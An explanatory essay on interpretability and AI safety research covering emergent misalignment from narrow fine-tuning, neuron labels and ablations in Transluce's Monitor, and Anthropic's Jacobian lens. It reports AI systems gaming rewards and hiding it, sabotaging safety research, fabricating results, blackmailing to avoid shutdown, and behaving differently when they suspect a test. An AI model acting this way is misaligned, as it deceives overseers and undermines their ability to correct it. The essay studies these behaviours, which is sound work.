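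Real differences between questions can easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose 10 questions in every 100 get a hostile answer 40 percent of the time and the other 90 get one 2 percent of the time. The average is 5.8 percent, but reporting only the first 10 gives 40 percent. Even the eight selected questions vary widely. The one about ruling the world gets a misaligned answer about half the time, while the one about three thoughts, which started the investigation, gets one about 5 percent of the time.

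So the 20 percent figure is correct for those eight questions but is a poor estimate for questions in general. The 5.9 percent figure is a better estimate, though it comes from 48 questions written by researchers, which are not a sample of what people ask chatbots. The finding depends only on the rate being clearly above that of the comparison models, and 5.9 percent is well above the original GPT-4o's rate of almost zero.

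The preregistered questions gave a less convincing result for other models. A referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3 percent or less, which is not far above the 1 or 2 percent that Evans attributes to randomness. The researchers responded with new results for GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates than GPT-4o on the same questions.

Neither percentage measures how malicious the model is. As Evans notes, a malicious model could answer a question about dinner guests innocently, so even a thoroughly misaligned model might not score 100 percent. Many of the published examples sound like a cartoon villain, and Evans says the group picked them partly because they were amusing and over the top. He isn't sure whether most of the misaligned answers are like that.

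### Did anyone expect it?

After the announcement, some people replied that the result was obvious, since a model trained to do something bad would naturally become bad. The researchers had anticipated this reaction. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from the time, quotes Evans's description of a survey they ran before publication. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, without saying which were real, and asked how surprising each would be. Overall, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

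Hiding the real results among plausible alternatives was a good idea, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The survey was small (Evans calls it "a little survey"), so it can't show that nobody could have predicted the effect. One commenter said he had expected that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others, but that he was still surprised. The survey also doesn't test whether the finding is true, and a result that experts consider unlikely needs stronger evidence.

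The same question came up in the review for *Nature*, where one referee argued that the effect was "readily explicable" from earlier work. Researchers had already found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so training that weakened this direction might weaken safety everywhere. The survey can't rule this out, since people can fail to notice that an effect follows from known facts. The jailbroken model is better evidence against the argument. It had stopped refusing most harmful requests without becoming hostile, while the insecure-code model had become hostile and still refused most of them.

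### Other training data and other models

The researchers next tried training data without code. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue 14,927 number sequences. Its continuations often included numbers such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and trained a fresh GPT-4o on the sequences. This model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Models trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o, or from one instructed to be helpful, gave almost none.

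Number sequences may be able to pass on misalignment even without the numbers' sinister associations, which are the obvious explanation. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a variation in which a GPT-4.1 model trained on the insecure code produced the sequences. The experimenters deleted every sequence containing any of a list of numbers with bad associations, and training on the rest could still pass on the misalignment.

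Other groups soon used text instead. Turner and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found misalignment rates of up to 40 percent. Quanta Magazine's comparison with the original 5.9 percent exaggerates the increase, because the 40 percent comes from the eight selected questions, on which GPT-4o's rate was 20 percent.

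The *Peer Review File* also gives results from Chua and colleagues, who trained several models on subtly harmful advice in different fields. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for two of them.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 18 | 48 |
| Legal advice | 5 | 40 |
| Security advice | 14 | 51 |

GPT-4.1 also reached 48 percent after training on the insecure code. The effect therefore occurs in models from several developers, but its size depends heavily on the model and the data. The effect is usually larger in stronger models. Evans suggests that a weak model may not recognise why unannounced security flaws are bad for the user, in which case training on them would not teach it malice that could generalise.

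Betley and colleagues also asked whether the effect depends on the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned the raw version of a Qwen coding model, but it answered every question with code, so they put their questions inside a small web program. The raw model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require assistant training, although insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to separate in this setting. For example, one answer was a line of code that displays "join my cult", which is both insecure code and a hostile message.

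Hardly anyone would train a product on 6,000 examples of sabotaged code, so it matters whether more ordinary training can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good examples with bad ones. Insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up at least 75 percent of the examples, but for bad medical advice 25 percent was enough. A model they trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Anthropic later got a stronger result with training closer to its normal process. As Evans tells 80,000 Hours, a Claude model that had learned to cheat on some of its coding tasks developed many unrelated bad behaviours, and tried to sabotage safety research when Anthropic had it work on real code.

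### The search for a persona

Evans tentatively suggests that fine-tuning a model to write bad code also affects its other behaviour because it changes the character of the assistant that the model is playing. The text that models learn from contains few characters who are malicious about Python but kind otherwise. A generally malicious character is more common in that text and fits the fine-tuning examples just as well, so it may be easier for the model to learn.

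Researchers have found internal evidence for something like this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activity into many distinct features. They found that training on insecure code strengthened a feature they called the "toxic persona", which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other features linked to the effect were related to sarcasm and deliberately bad advice, which may explain why so many of the answers sound like dark jokes. Strengthening or weakening such features changed how misaligned the model was. Soligo and colleagues found a direction in an open model's activity, and removing it reduced the misaligned answers.

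A referee doubted that the models had learned a persona, since it appeared in only a minority of answers. Evans describes the result as a mixture in which sometimes the old helpful assistant answers and sometimes a misaligned character does. That fits the data, but it makes the idea harder to refute, because a mixture could fit almost any rate of misaligned answers between 0 and 100 percent.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) challenges the idea that misaligned models converge on a common direction. It reports that a simpler quantity, the similarity between the model's internal activity and its activity on the training data, strongly predicts how evil an answer will be. The paper tested only training on fixed examples, not on rewards, but its account fits several earlier observations. Asking GPT-4o to answer in the form of Python code raised its misalignment rate, and GPT-4o mini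 showed almost no misalignment unless it was asked for code. Both explanations could be partly right if the misaligned persona becomes more active the more a question resembles the training data. In that case, the 20 and 5.9 percent would also depend on how far each set of questions was from code.

### How far it generalises

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the most sceptical of the recent studies, also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found the effect very sensitive to small details of the data. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, consistent with earlier reports that a little harmless training reverses the effect. This speed came largely from a difference in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. The results cast doubt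 on claims about how easily misalignment can be reversed, more than on whether it occurs.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) questions relying on a single misalignment rate, which depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and may also count a loss of ability as misalignment. It instead measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, compares each with the model before fine-tuning and with models trained on harmless data, and tests ability on its own. Judged by these measures, the usual rate still gives a fair idea of the overall size of the effect. But two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. The early comparisons between models are therefore more reliable for showing that behaviour changed than for describing how.

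The original study found no emergent misalignment when the model only saw bad examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues have since produced it that way. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such prompts usually show the model harmful answers and also lay them out as a series of questions and replies with the last reply left blank, which invites the model to continue in the same role. The paper therefore keeps the harmful text fixed and varies how the prompt presents it, for example as a retrieved document or as the model's own earlier reply.

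This matters in a prompt sandbox because a long session also fills up with the model's earlier replies. Watkins had a similar problem when he fed GPT-3's dark passages about " petertodd" back into his prompts. If a hostile answer appears late in a conversation, the simplest check is to ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation.

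## Why Llama said 9.8 is less than 9.11: reading neurons in an interface

In most of the cases so far, people noticed something odd in a model's text and looked inside the model later, if at all. In October 2024, the nonprofit lab Transluce released Monitor, an interface that lets a user do both in one session with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A user who gets a strange answer can see which neurons contributed to it, read a short English description of each, and switch groups of them off to see whether the answer changes.

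Its best-known example is an arithmetic mistake that language models often made in 2024, claiming that 9.8 is smaller than 9.11. When Llama did this, Monitor showed groups of neurons related to Bible verses, the 11 September attacks and gravity. After Transluce removed the Bible-verse neurons, Llama's accuracy on such comparisons rose by 21 percentage points. In a talk that year, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Transluce's co-founder Jacob Steinhardt said that Monitor had helped to show why models make the mistake. That is a stronger claim than the rise in accuracy, and whether it holds depends on what we can establish from each step of the interface.

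### How a neuron gets its label

Monitor covers 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of Llama's 32 layers. That is far too many to label by hand, so in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used language models instead, at about 4.6 cents per neuron.

Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(a · z) × (b · z).

Here *z* is the list of numbers that represents the text so far, *a* and *b* are weights the model learned in training, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs can mean different things. One neuron is strongly positive for phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative for places in the Pacific Northwest. Choi and colleagues therefore gave every neuron two labels.

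To label a neuron, the researchers ran Llama on chatbot conversations and web pages and kept the excerpts that activated the neuron most. A second model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, was given 10 to 20 of these excerpts and generated a description of what the highlighted words had in common. It generated 25 descriptions, each from a different selection of excerpts. A third model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, for every token in a new set of texts. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, and the highest-scoring description became the label.

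Scoring matters because a description can sound reasonable and still be useless. For a neuron in Llama's last layer, the description "terms from technical information or official documents" scored 0.01, while "the letters 'ab' in words such as 'stab' and 'LAB'" scored 0.86.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic labels had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels written by a human expert. But the program chose the best of 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three, and Choi and colleagues found that the best score rises with the number of attempts. The scores are correlations, so a label that scores 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the neuron's activation. With a different simulator, not specially trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human ones.

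Choi and colleagues also scored the labels mostly on texts where the labels should do well. To choose a label, they used 20 new texts that activated the neuron very strongly and only five random ones. They acknowledge that the labels may not describe what a neuron does at lower activations, and that the neurons contributing most to an answer are sometimes active only at those levels. This could easily apply to a neuron that responds strongly to scripture and weakly to decimals.

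### From an answer to a group of neurons

Many neurons are active on any prompt, and most have little to do with the answer. Attribution is an estimate of how much each one contributed. A common method is to multiply the neuron's activation by its gradient, the rate at which the answer's score changes when the activation changes:

attribution = activation × gradient.

The score could be how strongly Llama prefers "9.11" to "9.8". A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 gets an attribution of 2, so switching it off should lower that preference by about 2. The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly with the activation, but later layers can make the relationship more complicated, so measuring the actual effect requires switching the neuron off.

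Next, an automated system that Transluce calls an AI linter groups the relevant neurons into clusters by topic. A user can read a few clusters much faster than hundreds of labels, although Choi and colleagues say the linter sometimes fails to produce informative clusters. Any errors in the labels also carry over into the clusters. Ten neurons labelled "Bible verses" are not ten independent signs that Llama is treating a number as a Bible verse, because the same procedure generated all ten labels from the same collection of text.

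The user can then steer a cluster by multiplying its activations by a chosen number. Multiplying by 2 doubles them, and multiplying by 0 switches the neurons off, which is the simplest form of ablation. But if a neuron's activation is usually around 3, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they rarely receive, so researchers often set it to its average activation instead.

### Three claims about Bible verses

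The three topics are easy to connect with the numbers. Gravity accelerates a falling object at 9.8 metres per second squared, and Americans write 11 September as 9/11. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so if Llama processed the numbers as verses, it might rank 9.11 as larger.

This explanation combines three claims that need different evidence: that neurons labelled with Bible verses are active during the comparison, that removing them makes Llama more accurate, and that Llama makes the mistake because it reads the numbers as verses.

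Monitor measures the neurons' activity directly, but the word "Bible" comes from their labels. Choi and colleagues report that some of Llama's "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest that these neurons may represent several concepts at once.

Two descriptions of the same unit can also lead to different explanations of the mistake. Neuronpedia lists automatically generated labels for features that researchers extracted from one of Llama's middle layers. One labelling method describes one feature as "religious texts", while another describes it as a response to verse references and markers such as "1:16". Activity during arithmetic would be surprising if the unit responded to religious content, but a unit that responds to two numbers separated by a punctuation mark should be active for 9.11 whether or not Llama connects it with the Bible. Another feature has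 the labels "the" and, from the second method, Christian doctrinal terms.

The 21-point gain is evidence that removing the neurons helps, but how to interpret it depends on Llama's accuracy beforehand. Guessing would get half of these comparisons right. If Llama started at 30 percent, removing the neurons only raised its accuracy to about the level of guessing, perhaps by destroying whatever it had been relying on. If it started at 60 percent, it reached 81, which would suggest that Llama could compare decimals and the neurons were interfering. The number of comparisons also matters, since in a test of 20 the gain would be only about four more correct answers.

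The gain could also come from a change in which answers Llama tends to give. In 9.8 versus 9.11, the correct answer is the number with fewer digits. If the ablation made Llama more likely to choose the shorter number, or the number that came first, its accuracy on such pairs could rise without it getting better at comparing decimals. A good test would therefore include pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85, where the longer number is larger, and present every pair in both orders.

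### Random neurons as a control

Switching off almost any group of active neurons disturbs a model, and the disturbance may correct a wrong answer. The usual control is to switch off random neurons and see whether that helps as much.

Suppose the Bible cluster contains 100 neurons. A researcher draws 99 random groups of 100 neurons, switches off one group at a time and repeats all the comparisons. If none of the random groups raises accuracy by as much as 21 points, the Bible cluster ranks first out of 100 groups, which would happen only one time in 100 if it were no different from the others.

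But the random neurons should come from the same layers as the cluster and have similar attributions. Most neurons contribute little to any given answer, so switching off an arbitrary group would probably change nothing, and any group of highly active neurons would seem special by comparison. If the researcher tried several clusters and reported the one that helped most, each control should also be the best of several random groups.

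If the Bible cluster still came first, the researcher could conclude that these neurons contribute to the mistake more than similar ones do, but not that their connection with the Bible is the reason.

### Other explanations of the same mistake

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this kind of mistake to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 higher because 11 is more than 9. The same explanation applies to 9.8 and does not involve the Bible.

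Tokenization alone probably can't explain when the mistake happens. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same Llama model compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly in a chat or question-and-answer format but correctly in a simpler format, although the digits were the same. The result is also a problem for the Bible explanation, unless the chat format makes Llama more likely to read a number as a verse.

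Sandoval repaired the mistake completely without targeting any Bible neurons. He intervened on a single layer's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads were enough, while seven or fewer had no effect. He concludes that even and odd heads specialise in different things, which is a lot to infer from one mistake. But his repair shows that a successful intervention does not identify a unique cause, because an answer depends on a long chain of calculations and a change at any of several points could correct it.

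*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how models compare numbers correctly in two stages. Some neurons first compare numbers within particular ranges, and later neurons combine these results into a single internal direction that represents the answer and affects the output. If Llama compares numbers this way and Bible neurons cause its mistake, switching those neurons off should change the activity along that direction. If it doesn't, the neurons may be affecting the answer by some other route, such as a bias toward one of the two numbers.

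The explanations also make different predictions about new prompts, so anyone with a chat window could start to test them. For example, 731.8 and 731.11 cannot be verse references, because no book of the Bible has 731 chapters. If Llama errs because it reads the numbers as Bible verses, it should do much better on such pairs, and removing the Bible neurons should make little difference. If it errs because it compares 8 with 11, the mistakes should continue.

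### Rupees in "berry"

A comment on Transluce's launch announcement describes a similar repair. The commenter asked Llama how many rs there are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two.

The explanation makes sense of the mistake, but the comment reports only one prompt and no control, so the correct answer might have appeared for other reasons. If suppressing the neurons only made zero less likely, Llama would have had to give another number, and two is a plausible answer for a short word with a double letter.

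An interface like Monitor also makes it easy to keep trying. Suppose a user sees six clusters, and suppressing any one of them has a 20 percent chance of producing the right answer for reasons unrelated to its label. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%.

Whichever cluster worked, its label will then suggest a reason. If the neurons for Indian cities had failed and a cluster about fruit had worked, the user could have explained that too, since the question was about a berry.

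A few more questions would test the rupee explanation. If "rs" is the problem, Llama should do better when asked how many times the letter r appears in "berry", even with no neurons suppressed. Suppressing the rupee neurons should not help it count the ls in "jelly". If Llama says that "tiger" contains two rs while the neurons are suppressed, the suppression has changed which number it tends to give without improving its counting.

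### One neuron, three meanings

Before Monitor existed, researchers at Google had shown that a neuron's top examples can be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number in the final layer as a neuron, ran 624,712 sentences through the model, and looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most.

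Neuron 221 appeared to have a clear meaning in each of three text collections, but the three meanings had nothing in common. In a collection of Quora questions, its top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", which suggested a neuron for song titles. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a battle or a stadium plan. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

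To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four collections (the fourth was another sample of Wikipedia). Each set contained either a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. Two annotators judged each set.

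| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since annotators found them far more often in top examples than in random sentences. But they changed from one collection to another, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four. The random directions also showed patterns as often as the neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top examples is no evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent a concept.

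Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the collections of sentences, the geometry of BERT's representations, and the annotators. Each collection covers only a small part of the language, and BERT places each collection's sentences in a separate region. Within a region, BERT puts similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others.

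Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether unusual sentences caused the illusion, and it remained when they left out the most unusual 10 percent. One unusual sentence, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was among the top ten Quora sentences for 56 different neurons, and it is unlikely to represent what all 56 detect.

For each neuron, they checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as activation increased. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four collections. The smaller figure is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track something across different kinds of text.

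### Beyond the top examples

Choi and colleagues' method guards against part of this problem. They scored each label on new texts, so a label that fit the labelling model's 10 to 20 excerpts only by coincidence should score poorly. But the new texts came from the same mixture of chats and web pages as the old ones, so the score can't detect a pattern found only in that mixture. Neuron 221's "song titles" label might have scored well on new Quora questions. A better check of Llama's Bible neurons would be to look at their top examples in software release notes, sports results and price lists. If the top examples in the release notes were version numbers such as 9.11, "Bible verses" would be too narrow a label.

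Another improvement is to show examples from the whole range of a neuron's activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested how easily the examples for different units can be told apart. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are simplified copies of a model's layers trained to be easier to interpret. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest examples, but their scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores when it sampled from the full range. So a user who sees only the top examples will tend to think a neuron has a simpler meaning than it does, as with BERT.

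Replacing neurons with learned features does not entirely remove the difficulty. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58 to 83 percent of all feature activity, depending on model size. In one layer they examined closely, a typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same texts. The other features varied more when researchers retrained the transcoder, so a user who builds an explanation on one of them may not find that feature in the next version of the tool.

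A neuron can also score well at detecting a phrase while responding mainly to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases, testing 1,500 phrases. The chosen neurons averaged 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that most strongly activated each neuron almost never contained its phrase. For transcoder features, the top text contained the phrase 75.6 percent of the time.

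### Testing labels by changing activations

If a label is right, changing the neuron should change the model's output in a way that matches the label. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Choi and colleagues' labels this way in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked Llama for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found 257 neurons with high attribution. They picked 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted them into six clusters, such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

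They then steered each of the six clusters, and five changed Llama's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for instance, made Llama name the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" cluster did not change the top answer, although its labels seemed to fit the question as well as the others did. Without the steering test, this cluster would have looked like a necessary step in Llama's reasoning.

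This is better evidence than a label that seems relevant, but Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by reading their labels, and they chose how strongly to steer each cluster. They tested one neuron more thoroughly. Its label mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They changed its activation on 50 questions of the same kind, and could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them, for example from Austin to Texas. The Bible and rupee explanations need a similar test on many questions.

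They also measured whether a group of neurons is enough to produce a behaviour. They set all the other neurons to their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (score with only the group − score with no neurons) / (score of the full model − score with no neurons),

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. A value of 1 means that the group accounts for the whole behaviour. For choosing the right verb form after a singular or plural noun, such as "is" or "are", about 200 neurons came close to 1 on sentences that had played no part in selecting them. When the researchers set those 200 to their averages and left the rest alone, the preference for the right form almost disappeared. Raising accuracy by removing some neurons, as Transluce did, shows that they contribute to the mistake but not how much of it they explain.

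The result of an ablation can also depend on how researchers choose the neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English and tested whether switching them off mainly damaged that language. With neurons chosen by a measure that combines activation and gradient, the Chinese effect was clear in all 17 models, but the English effect was clear in only five. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone in nine of the models, each language showed a clear effect in seven of the nine. The selection method also affected which number neurons they found. When they selected only neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily with a number, they found none that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range. With a different method, such neurons made up up to 43 percent of those selected in some models.

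Researchers disagree about what some causal tests show. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions on combinations of neurons can create interpretability illusions of their own. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that their definition of an illusion is too broad because it would also rule out explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the intervention method.

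## The Jacobian lens: a public tool for suggesting hypotheses

The Jacobian lens takes a model's internal state partway through a prompt and lists the words that this state generally makes the model more likely to write, either next or later. These words come from the model's own vocabulary, whereas Monitor's neuron labels came from a second language model and could be too narrow or wrong. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explained the research to general readers on 6 July, and within days anyone could try the lens on open models through Neuronpedia.

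### From an internal state to a list of words

A language model processes a prompt in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts this list into scores for the possible next tokens. In the middle layers the list holds intermediate results in a form that people can't read.

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final conversion to the middle layer's list and shows which tokens score highest. As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, this assumes that the middle layer represents things in the same way as the last layer. That is roughly true near the end of the model and less true further back.

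The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. Let *h* be the list of numbers at one layer and one token, and let *f* be the list at the final layer, at the same token or a later one. Researchers calculate how much each number in *f* would change if each number in *h* changed very slightly. This gives a table of rates of change, called a Jacobian and written ∂f/∂h. They then take the average:

J = average of ∂f / ∂h.

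The average covers every position of *h*, every position of *f* from there to the end of the text, and 1,000 prompts resembling the model's original training text. Each layer gets its own *J*. To read a state, the software calculates

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Here *J · h* estimates the state's effect on the final layer, and norm is the rescaling that the model does before its final conversion. *W* is the model's table for turning the final list into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the words by probability gives the ranked list. The logit lens is the same formula without *J*.

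Averaging separates a general tendency to write "spider" from the way the idea of a spider is used in one particular sentence, but it also makes the translation only approximate for any given prompt.

Counting effects on later tokens also matters. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who reviewed the research at Anthropic's invitation, gives the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" on reaching "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens shows which word is likely to come next, so it may miss "basketball" at that point. Nanda notes that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the Jacobian to a single token, the lens scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

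*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of the difference between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. Models were prompted to think of a sport without naming it, and one described the thud of a boot against a sphere. At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. This reading was selected as characteristic of the model, so it doesn't show how often the difference occurs.

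According to Gurnee and colleagues, the two lenses largely agree in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model and mainly shows the next word in the last few layers. The interesting readings come from the layers in between.

### Spiders, ants and legs

On Neuronpedia, a visitor chooses a model, types a prompt and reads the top words for each layer at each token. The site has ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. In the site's own example, a user asks Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spiders" as the top word, although it isn't in the question.

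The visitor can then swap one word for another. Each word corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state. The software measures how much of the state lies along each of the two directions, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its top answer changed from 8 to 6.

This is better evidence than a wrong answer alone, because almost any damage can make the model answer wrongly, but few kinds of damage would make it give the number of legs on an ant. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

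The swap could also work because the direction for "spider" partly overlaps with the direction for "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the numbers. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly should work at the same depth in the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the middle step, such as the animal, took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the middle step before it has the answer.

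*J-Space*, a commentary on the research, adds that a claimed representation should be reusable across contexts. If a direction stands for France, swapping it for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 such swaps, with countries, months, animals and numbers. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 cases, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps worked most reliably, and number swaps worked poorly.

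So a failed swap on Neuronpedia doesn't show that the word on the screen was irrelevant. A successful swap should also be interpreted carefully, particularly on small models, which Neuronpedia warns are easy to steer too strongly. It says swapping at fewer layers works better. As with Monitor's clusters, a visitor who tries enough layers may get the expected answer by luck. They could avoid this by choosing the layers on one question and keeping them fixed for twenty new ones.

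### Explanations suggested by unexpected words

The spider question has a middle step that anyone could guess. The lens is more useful when a model does something odd and nobody knows why.

One such case came from an audit of Opus 4.5, in which an auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the agent returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored these results and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability. Someone reading only the transcript might suspect the model of covering up bad news about its developer.

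When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a point inside the fabricated results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". They concluded that the model had treated the results as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to manipulate an AI system. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on first reading.

They checked this explanation less thoroughly than the spider example and report no intervention for it. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "disclosure", which is compatible with the explanation but doesn't test it. A direct test would suppress the direction for "injection" and related words, generate the answer many times, and see whether the model mentions the alarming results more often. Even if it does, suspicion of the results would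 explain why the model left them out, but not why it made up others.

The second case had a better comparison. Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, and to hide this from users. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers. Both words appeared consistently, even on unrelated questions such as arithmetic. Neither word appeared on any prompt when they applied the lens to a model without the hidden goal, or when they applied the logit lens to the trained model.

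The comparison makes it very unlikely that the two words are common noise. But the researchers already knew the secret, and the same lists mostly contained ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". Someone who didn't know what to look for might have overlooked "bias". Nanda was impressed by the result but warns that heavy training on a narrow subject can leave a model always thinking about it. Another useful control would be a model trained on the same facts about reward models, but not trained to exploit them. If it also produced "reward" and "bias", the words would be evidence of what the model had read rather than what it was trying to do.

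In the third case, the lens corrected a label. One internal feature in a Claude model was most active on scientific prose, including passages about the Hubble constant and a conference in Tallinn, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical exposition". The lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for it, which suggested that it responded to text that seemed fabricated. The feature was also active on hoax papers, which fitted this interpretation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it while the model read a fictional blackmail scenario, the model identified the scenario as a test in 10 of 50 runs, compared with 28 without the suppression.

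The word "fake" also appeared when Opus 4.6 was about to insert an invented bug into some code and present it as a real discovery. In the search example it apparently referred to someone else's deception, and in the bug example to the model's own. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a collection of words without showing how they are related, so the researcher has to work that out, usually by reading the transcript. A monitor that raised an alarm at every "fake" would not distinguish between a model detecting deception and a model engaging in it.

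### Testing the blackmail explanation

The blackmail scenario gave the most direct test of whether such words affect behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". To test whether suspicion of a test was keeping the model from blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". The model then said it was being tested in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

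If removing the words had no effect, all 13 attempts would fall in the altered group by chance only about once in 8,000 times. But Nanda has a simpler explanation for part of the result. Removing the direction for "test" may just stop the model from writing that word. Because a model's earlier text affects what it writes next, a model that doesn't write that it might be in a test may then behave differently.

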